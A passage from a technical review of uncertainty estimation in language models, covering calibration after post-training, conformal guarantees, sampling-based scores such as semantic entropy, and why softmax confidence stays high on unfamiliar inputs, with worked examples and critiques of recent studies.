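On unfamiliar topics, these trained predictors gave roughly what token entropy over the options would have given without any training. That is still useful, because consistency often goes with accuracy, and the 0.81 correlation on medical questions is strong. The predictors' extra ability to recognise confident errors was limited to questions similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could. The study tested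 only small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

A second experiment trained a model to state its confidence on trivia questions and tested it on mathematics. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about an answer it had already given and then state the probability that the answer was wrong. For one version, the reward was a Brier score comparing the stated probability with whether the answer was actually wrong. For the other, they sampled several answers to each training question, measured how widely the meanings varied, and used Platt scaling to convert this spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a probability close to the converted one.

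| Training | ECE, trivia | ECE, maths | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.519 | 0.538 |
| None, but prompted to reason | 34.2% | 22.3% | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Reward from right and wrong answers | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.834 | 0.669 |
| Reward from spread of answers | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.815 | 0.667 |

The version trained on the spread of answers was even better calibrated on mathematics than on trivia. But its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.667, little better than the untrained model prompted to reason, so a threshold would have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on the mathematics problems. Jenane and colleagues describe this as robust generalisation, which fits the calibration result but overstates the ranking result. The version trained on right and wrong answers lost both calibration and ranking. These results come from one small model and one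 change of subject, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Scores fitted without marked answers have the same weakness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits confidence to whether a model's answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, this gave an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that uses token probabilities as its input was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the raw token probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from dataset to dataset.

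### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to offer more than these methods, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on how good the model is. In its basic form, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers, and give each a score for how implausible the model found the right answer, such as one minus its probability.
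2. Sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. There is therefore a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds for poor models as well as good ones, but a poor model's sets are larger.

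The argument assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. A change in the kind of question breaks exchangeability, because the right answers to the new questions may have systematically worse scores and would then no longer be equally likely to fall in each of the 100 places.

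The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Suppose the set contains the right answer 95% of the time for one kind of question and 45% of the time for another. If nine questions in ten are of the first kind, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but a user who asks only the second kind will get a set containing the right answer 45% of the time.

Conformal risk control applies similar reasoning to thresholds. It can limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, counting withheld answers as harmless. With n marked questions, of which W would receive a wrong answer at a given threshold, the developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

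(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1 treats the next question as an error, to be safe. In the hypothetical example, the threshold of 0.7 showed 56 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, which gives 5.7% and satisfies a limit of 6%. On the even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the same threshold showed 148 wrong answers, or 14.8%. The limit also covers all questions and not only the ones answered. A system that answers half its questions under a 10% limit can be wrong on a fifth of what it shows.

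*Binary Agreement* acknowledges that a shift between the calibration and test data "nullifies the distribution-free guarantee". The threshold can then be too strict as well as too lenient. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for a Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, and applied it to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model answered only 28.8% of the questions, although a threshold set on ARC itself let it answer 69.5% within the same error limit.

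The paper concludes that thresholds need marked examples from the new source, so the method cannot be used where none exist. When the system moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended questions, it answered nothing no matter how many marked TriviaQA examples it had. The paper attributes this to differences in scores and error rates between the two datasets. But conformal risk control also withholds every answer when no threshold meets the error limit, so the confidence score may have been too weak to identify a group of answers with few enough errors.

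## Multiple-choice science questions and instruction-tuned models

A confidence threshold can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model changes. Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, to give answers that people prefer, and sometimes to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This post-training makes the model more useful, but it can also push almost all the probability onto one answer, even when that answer is wrong.

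Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, looked for this effect in up to 20 open-weight models. In one experiment, they measured confidence as the probability of a single answer label. In the other, they tested confidence scores for long answers, using 685,000 responses from 12 models to science and mathematics questions in seven datasets.

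### The probability of a label

In the label experiment, the prompt contains three solved examples followed by a new question with options A, B, C and D, and the model must reply with one letter. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.60, A 0.20, B 0.08 and D 0.04, leaving 0.08 for all other tokens. Müller and colleagues rescale the four label probabilities to sum to 1, as grammar-constrained decoding does with valid tokens, and use the highest rescaled probability as the model's confidence, which here is 0.60 / 0.92 = 0.65.

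This rescaling affects base models most. With the prompt used for the main results, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four labels on average, and base models only 24%. A plainer prompt raised the base models' share to 59% but lowered the tuned models' share to 36%. The base models were therefore tested with a prompt that suited them badly, and their confidence is often a ratio of small numbers. They were still better calibrated than the tuned models in most model families.

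The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

### What changes after post-training

Earlier work had found the same loss of calibration. Müller and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that ECE worsened after instruction tuning but did not analyse how the scores had shifted. They also cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who reported that base models were better calibrated than tuned ones and proposed asking the model to state a probability in words instead.

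Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one label for almost every question, a pattern they call polarisation. They report it on all four datasets, including the factual questions of MMLU. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

A simple calculation suggests why post-training could do this. Suppose the model has no way to tell two answers apart beyond the fact that A is right 60% of the time in such cases and B 40%. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Training a base model maximises the expected log-probability of the correct token:

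0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.6, so the model learns the true frequency. Now suppose that later training samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right. The expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is always to answer A, and the information that A is right only 60% of the time disappears from the probabilities. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits the effect, and different penalties could produce different amounts of polarisation. Müller and colleagues could not test any such explanation, because the providers don't disclose how they trained their models.

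The reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were polarised. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probability spread over several labels and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues observe that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 generate longer discussions of several options.

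The pattern across providers is based on six reasoning models, and only OpenAI and DeepSeek have more than one. The evidence on Magistral is even weaker because the model repeatedly failed to finish its reasoning. Müller and colleagues cut the text off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer, so its label probabilities may differ from those it would give after reaching a conclusion by itself.

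The label probability also measures something different in a reasoning model, because it depends on the chain of reasoning r that the model has just written. The model's overall probability of answering C is an average over all the chains it might have written:

P(C | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(C | x, r)

Suppose six in ten reasoning chains conclude that the answer is C and four conclude that it is A, and the model gives the label matching its conclusion a probability of 0.99. A single run then shows a confidence of 0.99, although P(C | x) is about 0.6. The high value means that the label agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong. Any model that reasons before it answers should therefore show some polarisation, and the spread in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 is the more surprising result.

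### How ECE can hide the problem

A polarised model can have a very low ECE if its constant confidence happens to equal its accuracy. The table compares a hypothetical polarised model with one whose confidence varies. The second model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to half its answers, 85% of which are right, and 0.50 to the other half, 55% of which are right.

| Model and questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
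|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised, easy questions | 0.95 throughout | 95% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Polarised, hard questions | 0.95 throughout | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Varied, mixed questions | 0.90 or 0.50 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The polarised model's ECE is simply the gap between 95% and its accuracy, so it depends on how hard the questions are.

If a model's confidence is always close to 1, its ECE is close to its error rate and will rise on any harder test. Müller and colleagues recommend plotting the scores alongside ECE for this reason. The same problem complicates their conclusion that label probabilities become unreliable when a question needs several steps of reasoning, which they base on ECE being much higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU.

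Something similar seems to have happened in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 uncertainty methods. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B, mean token entropy had the best ECE of 16 methods, 0.055, but an AUROC of only 0.590. Its Brier score was 0.248, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores. The confidence was therefore probably near 0.5 for most answers, and the model was right about half the time.

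Müller and colleagues also claim that recalibration, for example by temperature scaling, cannot fix a polarised score because the information has been lost. This is true if the score is exactly constant, but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look alike on a plot and are far apart as logits, so they might still rank answers usefully. AUROC would show whether they do. The study calculates it but does not use it as a criterion.

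### Post-training or unfamiliar questions?

Post-training and unfamiliar input can each lead a model to give a wrong answer with a probability near 1. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would need to test the same model before and after post-training, on questions known to be inside and outside its training data.

| Cause | Base model, familiar | Base model, unfamiliar | Tuned model, familiar | Tuned model, unfamiliar |
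|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | informative | informative | nearly constant | nearly constant |
| Unfamiliar input | informative | too high | informative | too high |

Müller and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same questions, so their results are evidence that post-training matters. The results are not evidence about unfamiliar input, because the study did not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. The researchers had no access to the training data, and GPQA is harder than MMLU but not necessarily less familiar.

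The study is also observational, and some of its pairs are not strictly the same model before and after instruction tuning. For instance, it compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3. A stronger test would start with one base model and record its label probabilities after each stage of post-training. Müller and colleagues call for this kind of experiment.

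The two causes also need different checks. A developer can detect polarisation by looking at how scores are distributed on ordinary questions, without marking the answers, but detecting overconfidence on unfamiliar questions usually requires marked answers.

### Comparing several answers

If one run hides the model's uncertainty, several runs may reveal it. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

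1. Sample several answers to the same question, at a temperature that allows them to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. For free text, a second model usually checks whether two answers imply each other. For multiple choice, it is enough to compare the letters.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, q_c. Some versions use the answers' probabilities instead of counting them.
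4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c

Suppose a model is asked five times for the main gas in the atmosphere of Mars, and it answers "carbon dioxide" twice and "CO2", "mostly carbon dioxide" and "nitrogen" once each. Counting each distinct string separately gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.92 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning changes the shares to 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

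Answer consistency uses the same samples but gives a score to each answer. The score for answer i is the share of the other n − 1 answers that agree with it:

AC_i = (number of other answers that agree with answer i) / (n − 1)

Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem ten times and gets 42 seven times, 36 twice and 40 once. Each answer's score is the share of the other nine answers that match it, so each 42 scores 6/9, or 0.67, each 36 scores 0.11, and the 40 scores 0. Müller and colleagues also count the answer itself in their plots, which changes the scores to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the score runs from 0 to 1, an evaluator can compare it directly with accuracy, whereas semantic entropy must first be converted to that scale.

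Both methods estimate the average in the equation for P(C | x), which is the distribution of the model's answers over all the reasoning it might have written. They can therefore detect uncertainty even when the final label in every run has a probability of 0.99.

### Scores for long answers

Müller and colleagues compared answer consistency with three other scores. The first was the model's own stated probability that its answer was right. The second, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked to label its own answer true or false. The third was claim-conditioned probability, which ignores rewording that doesn't change the meaning, multiplied over all the tokens of the response.

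Each dataset supplied 250 questions, and the models answered every prompt ten times. All four scores were calculated from the same stored responses, so differences between the scores could not come from chance differences in sampling.

Answer consistency was the only measure that was well calibrated across models and datasets. Stated probabilities clustered on a few high values, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Müller and colleagues attribute P(True)'s failure to polarisation, since P(True) is itself a token probability.

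Claim-conditioned probability failed for a different reason. It multiplies one factor per token, and GPQA responses averaged 2,403 tokens. If every factor were 0.999, the product would still be only 0.09, so long answers scored near zero even when they were right. This failure is weak evidence about the score's original use on single claims, where it did moderately well on Mistral's biographies.

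The comparison left out some strong competitors. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity because it is not on a scale from 0 to 1, although its reciprocal, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is. They excluded semantic entropy because they regard it as a method for individual claims, and splitting long answers into claims had produced many trivial ones, sometimes hundreds. Semantic entropy doesn't need that step if only the final answers are compared, as in the Mars example. Answer consistency therefore beat three alternatives, but how it would compare with semantic entropy or a length-normalised token score is still unknown.

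The multiple-choice results also need careful reading because the models judged each option separately. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Confidence in these yes-or-no judgements is easier to get right than confidence in a choice among four. But higher agreement also went with higher accuracy on the arithmetic questions, which had no options to reject.

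This method uses many tokens. Reasoning models wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, so ten responses take about 42,000 tokens, and the benchmark required ten for each of the four options. Answers are also hard to group unless they end in a letter or a number. Two long explanations may agree on one point and differ on another, and somebody has to decide whether they count as the same answer.

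### The same wrong answer every time

Neither method can detect an error that the model makes consistently. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, answer consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the same values as when all ten are correct. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same distribution.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge this case but conclude that it was not systematic in their tests. It seems to have been common in one model from a later study. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested semantic entropy as a way of choosing hard questions to send to a larger model. Gemma3-1B got between 35% and 60% of the answers wrong in each of five small tests, but its samples nearly always agreed. Its semantic entropy therefore stayed close to zero, and the system had no signal for sending questions to the larger model.

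### Token scores in current benchmarks

Token probabilities may still be useful for other kinds of answer, even if labels are polarised. The table gives AUROCs from Ou and colleagues for short answers to TriviaQA questions. Deg is a sampling method that measures how closely sampled answers agree, averaged over every pair.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
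| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.590 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

For Qwen3 4B, sequence probability beat both sampling methods by about nine points while using a fraction of the compute, but for Llama 3.2 3B it trailed them by more than 20 points. Over all seven of the study's metrics, Deg and a closely related method had the best average rank, followed by sequence probability, though the ranking for any one model can differ substantially from this average.

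When Qwen3 1.7B wrote out its reasoning before answering TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of sequence probability rose only from 0.676 to 0.692, while that of Deg rose from 0.699 to 0.844. This fits the idea that much of a reasoning model's uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning it writes. In the short-answer test on programming problems, where two correct programs can look very different, perplexity did better than Deg. The scores for the same model were 0.638 and 0.546, though the gap is uncertain because there were only 164 problems.

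*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports results for token scores that are well above most of Ou and colleagues' figures. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the plain probability of the response had an AUROC of 0.861 to 0.891 on TriviaQA, 0.731 to 0.785 on Natural Questions and 0.695 to 0.747 on WebQuestions. The models were mostly larger than Ou and colleagues'. Their names also suggest that they were base models, which would fit with the damage post-training does.

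Cao and colleagues then improve the score by adding up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings. If the model writes "television", the probability it gave to "TV" also counts. They group the vocabulary once, in advance, by comparing the vectors the model stores for each token. They also count tokens that begin the same word, such as "tele". The answer's score is the product of these summed probabilities.

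For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.827 on Natural Questions and from 0.891 to 0.902 on TriviaQA. The results were comparable to those of the best sampling methods but required only one response. It added 98% less running time on average than claim-conditioned probability, which needs a second model to compare meanings. However, the groups don't account for context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with the wrong words.

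### Where reasoning goes wrong

Averaging a confidence signal over a long chain of reasoning can hide the point where the reasoning fails. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 working on competition mathematics. They split each chain at its blank lines and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, mark each segment as valid or invalid. They counted a failure as starting wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

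More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. Mean token entropy was much higher in the segment where the failure began than in the segments around it. Invalid segments also had higher entropy than valid ones overall. After the failure began, the model usually continued with coherent steps that built on the error, and wrong chains were much longer than right ones.

The rise resembles what van der Poel and colleagues found at the start of unsupported spans in summaries. It seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that arithmetic chains from a reasoning model had lower maximum entropy when they contained an error. But Goel and colleagues planted their errors, while the model itself made the errors in Zhu and colleagues' chains. A model may well spread its probability over several next steps just before it chooses a wrong one, and it makes no such choice when the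 error is planted.

Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid segment of each failed reasoning chain, and more than 20% of the chains reached the right answer at least once. The model could therefore solve some of the problems it had failed. Their method, GUARD, uses entropy to find where the reasoning goes wrong. If entropy at the start of a new segment is high compared with the chain so far, GUARD generates three short continuations, two of which begin with a prompt to reconsider, and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. They report more reliable reasoning on several benchmarks.

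The evidence consists of averages from one small model. A clear difference in average entropy isn't enough to estimate how many harmless segments a threshold would also flag. Many steps in a proof have several good continuations, which can raise entropy even when there is no error. Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy could also select a mistake that the model is confident in.

*Probability is Not Enough* found that token scores were badly calibrated for a whole chain of reasoning. Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the average ECE was 39.3% for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 42.4% for the arithmetic mean and 32.7% for a score based on entropy. The paper's alternative runs a second model over the same text and counts the tokens at which the two models' predictions differ strongly, ignoring the size of the probabilities. Confidence starts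 at 0.95 and falls in equal steps to 0.05 at ten such tokens. This method had an average ECE of 13.0%.

That advantage may depend on how the paper chose its test answers. Qwen2.5 7B solved 76.1% of MATH-500 problems and 12.6% of AIME24 problems, but the ECE of its geometric mean was almost the same on both, at 43.6% and 42.8%. If the test answers had been right at those rates, a score that is always near 0.95 would have had an ECE of about 19% on MATH-500 and 82% on AIME24. Values in the low forties on both sets suggest that the test used roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A scale centred on 0.5 suits such a mixture, but might do much worse on problems that the model nearly always solves.

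### Is token entropy blind in small models?

Mudgal makes the stronger claim that token entropy is "blind" in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The study paired four small models with larger ones in seven combinations and tested each pair on five question sets. In 32 of the 35 cases, the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether its answers were right or wrong. Mudgal attributes this to small models giving answers of two to five tokens and assigning each token a probability above 0.999.

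The study's example contradicts this. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered D to a question whose correct answer was B, with a reported token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 then gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of at least three of the five samples being another letter would be about one in 100 million. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, which makes the chance even smaller. The study also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability. With D at 0.999, it would keep only D, so all five samples would be D.

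The sampled shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 imply an entropy of about 1.9 bits at the token where the model chooses its letter, or 0.38 bits when averaged over a five-token answer. Five samples give only a rough estimate, but no plausible error would bring it down to zero.

Samples from the same prompt can diverge only at a token where the model gave real probability to more than one option. If the entropy is low but the samples disagree, the two are therefore unlikely to describe the same distribution. The entropy may have come from a different prompt, a different decoding setting, or the wrong position in the output. If a model did put 0.999 on one letter without reasoning first, its samples would agree, and semantic entropy would also fail to detect a wrong answer.

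Other results also point to problems with the measurements. WinoGrande questions have two options each, so guessing would get about 50% right, yet Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored between 5% and 8%. The program probably couldn't read many of the answers. If so, some of the disagreement between samples may also come from differences in format.

The tests were also very small, with 20 to 50 questions each and 15 more for setting the threshold. Qwen2.5 0.5B alone scored 36%, 25% and 45% on ARC-Challenge in its three pairings, although the larger model does not affect that score. With 20 questions, one answer changes the result by five points, and the standard error is about eleven points.

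Mudgal reports accuracy gains of up to 50 percentage points from sending questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model. Sending randomly chosen questions to a much better model would also raise accuracy, and the study doesn't compare the two methods, so the gains don't show that semantic entropy is a good way to choose which questions to send.

Ou and colleagues also report TriviaQA results for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the same small models. Its mean token entropy and perplexity were weak confidence signals there, but their advantage over guessing was far larger than the reported error of less than 0.01.

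## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Token probabilities can stay high on unfamiliar inputs because they only compare possible next tokens with one another. They don't measure how likely the input was, and training shapes the comparison only for inputs like the training data. For example, an English-German translation model copied French sentences into its output with high confidence, and a question-answering model was slightly more confident in a meaningless answer to a Russian question than in a correct answer to the English version.

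### What the softmax leaves out

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Suppose a model gives one token a logit of 25 and 50,000 other tokens a logit of 5. On a stranger input, every logit is 30 lower, so the leading token has −5 and the others have −25. The gap is 20 in both cases, and so the leading token's probability is the same:

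1 / (1 + 50,000 × exp(−20)) = 0.9999

Even if low logits meant that every token fitted badly, the probabilities could not show it, because they have to sum to one. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. It might output 0.15 for one animal and 0.85 for the other.

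Even a perfect classifier can be confident on an unfamiliar input. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a picture of a cactus has a probability density of 10⁻³⁰ among pictures of dogs and 10⁻³⁴ among pictures of cats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "dog" is 10⁻³⁰ / (10⁻³⁰ + 10⁻³⁴), or 0.9999. This is correct given that the picture shows one of the two animals, but it doesn't measure how improbable the picture was.

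Gillis and Trappenberg list a detection score called free energy, which depends on the overall level of the logits. It is based on Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so it changes when the same constant is added to every logit. But ordinary training doesn't tie this level to how familiar the input is, because the training loss, like the token probabilities, depends only on the gaps between logits. Users of commercial interfaces also can't calculate free energy, because the interfaces usually return log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that these determine the logits only up to a constant.

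Training widens the gap between the right token's score and the scores of the other tokens on each training example. It does not directly control the gaps on inputs absent from the training data, which result from weights fitted to other examples. Those weights produce large gaps on familiar text, and there is no general reason for the gaps to shrink on unfamiliar text.

### Random noise and a digit classifier

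In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small neural classifier to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.7%. When they gave it images of random noise, its maximum softmax probability averaged 91%.

Yet the same score separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network usually gave real digits an even higher probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern in every pair of familiar and unfamiliar data they tested. The table shows some of these pairs.

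| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Average maximum probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| Newswire | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
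| Newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" concludes that the probabilities are misleading as a direct measure of confidence but useful for ranking examples. The ranking results look slightly better than they should, because the familiar group contained only examples that the model classified correctly. The weakest result came from a model that labels each word with its part of speech, trained on newswire and tested on weblogs. The two are close in style, so the model's high confidence on weblogs may often have been justified.

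The score beat chance on all these tasks but fell below 0.5 in several experiments with translators and summarisers. Data uncertainty probably explains much of the difference. A clearly written digit has one right label, so a good classifier gives it a probability near 1, and an unfamiliar image can hardly score higher. A news summary has many valid continuations, so even familiar articles get moderate token probabilities, and copied or repetitive text can easily score higher. This account fits research described by Fakour and colleagues, which found that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs reasonably well in deep networks with high-dimensional data, provided that data uncertainty is low.

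### A theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for one family of classifiers, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof needs three premises:

1. The network is piecewise affine. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of such units and the usual linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector.
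2. Inputs can grow without limit. Multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, and beyond some point αx stays in a single region for good.
3. No two rows of V are identical within a region, so no two classes respond to a change in the input in exactly the same way.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k and v_j are rows of V. For almost every x, the first term is not zero, so the gap grows in proportion to α and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

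With two classes and a gap of 0.2α − 1, the probability of class k is 0.31 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 50. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. At a temperature of 2, the probability reaches 0.9999 at α = 95 instead of 50. The third premise is mild, since Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine it failing in a normally trained network.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to inputs with a single extreme value, such as a medical record with an impossible blood pressure. They showed that as that value grows, the uncertainty of a ReLU classifier settles at a fixed level, under a similar condition on V. This level need not be close to zero, but making the value more extreme eventually stops raising the uncertainty. The result also covers ensembles, including measures of how much their members disagree.

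High confidence far from the training data depends on the structure of ReLU networks as well as on the softmax. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, which compute logits from the distances between an input and the training points. When an input is far from all the training points, every logit in a radial basis function network approaches zero, so the softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

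Training can also lower confidence on the kinds of unfamiliar input it includes. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to spread their probability evenly over the classes when given noise. Classifiers trained on ordinary noise images were still highly confident on inputs close to those images, so the researchers searched around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and also on photographs from unrelated datasets.

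The theorem does not strictly apply even to images, because pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not apply to Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, which was not piecewise affine because it used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The theorem describes a classifier's confidence only in the limit of infinite distance, so measuring it at realistic distances requires experiments.

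### Does the theorem apply to transformers?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do not satisfy the theorem's first two premises. A transformer is not piecewise affine, because its attention layers multiply different functions of the input together. Its inputs also cannot be scaled up without limit, because every prompt, however long or strange, is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a fixed vector.

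Most transformers also normalise the final internal vector before computing the logits. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

x̂ = x / √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

If every entry of x becomes ten times larger, so does the divisor, and x̂ stays the same. *Traveling Words* (2023) points out that all final vectors then have the same length, √d, so only their direction affects the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues show that the logits therefore lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse of limited size. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a similar bound for the output of any transformer with a final normalisation layer, whatever its inner layers do.

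The gap between two logits therefore cannot grow forever, but it can still be large. Leaving out the learned scale and offset that many models apply after normalising, the gap is

zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x̂ = √d × |wᵢ − wⱼ| × cos θ

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the output vectors of the two tokens and θ is the angle between their difference and x̂. Suppose d is 4,096, so that √d is 64, and the difference between the two token vectors has length 1. The largest possible gap is then 64, and any angle below about 72 degrees gives a gap of more than 20. A lead of 20 over each of 50,000 other tokens is enough for a probability of 0.9999.

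Normalisation thus prevents the limit in the theorem, but the model can still be overconfident. Hein and colleagues' proof does not explain the failures in translation and summarisation, but the argument about the softmax still applies. An unfamiliar prompt produces a final vector with some direction, and training gives no reason to expect nearly equal logits in that direction. In generated text, the model's own earlier words can then make the next ones easier to predict, whatever the input was.

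A model's internal vectors can contain information about errors that is missing from its output probabilities. Goel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these vectors in five small model variants to detect wrong intermediate results planted in chains of arithmetic. The classifiers had an AUROC above 0.98 on every variant, while the token scores reported for comparison never exceeded 0.70. A planted error is different from an unfamiliar input, but the result helps explain how density scores, which also use internal vectors, can work when token probabilities fail. The same classifiers were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

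### Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty

One model's distribution can't separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, but comparing several independently trained models might. Their predictions should agree where the training data determines the answer and may differ by chance where it doesn't.

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales apply to translation and speech recognition the same measure of knowledge uncertainty that Xiao and Wang used for image captions. For an ensemble of M models, let P_m be the next-token distribution of model m and P̄ the average of all M distributions:

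knowledge uncertainty = H(P̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(P_m)

The first term is total uncertainty and the second is expected data uncertainty. Their difference is the mutual information between the token and the choice of model. This is the average amount one would learn about the token from knowing which model produced the prediction, and it is zero if all the models give the same distribution.

The table applies these formulas to three ensembles of ten models, each choosing between two tokens. Values are in bits.

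| Predictions | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five say 99/1 and five say 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All ten say 99/1 on a foreign input | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

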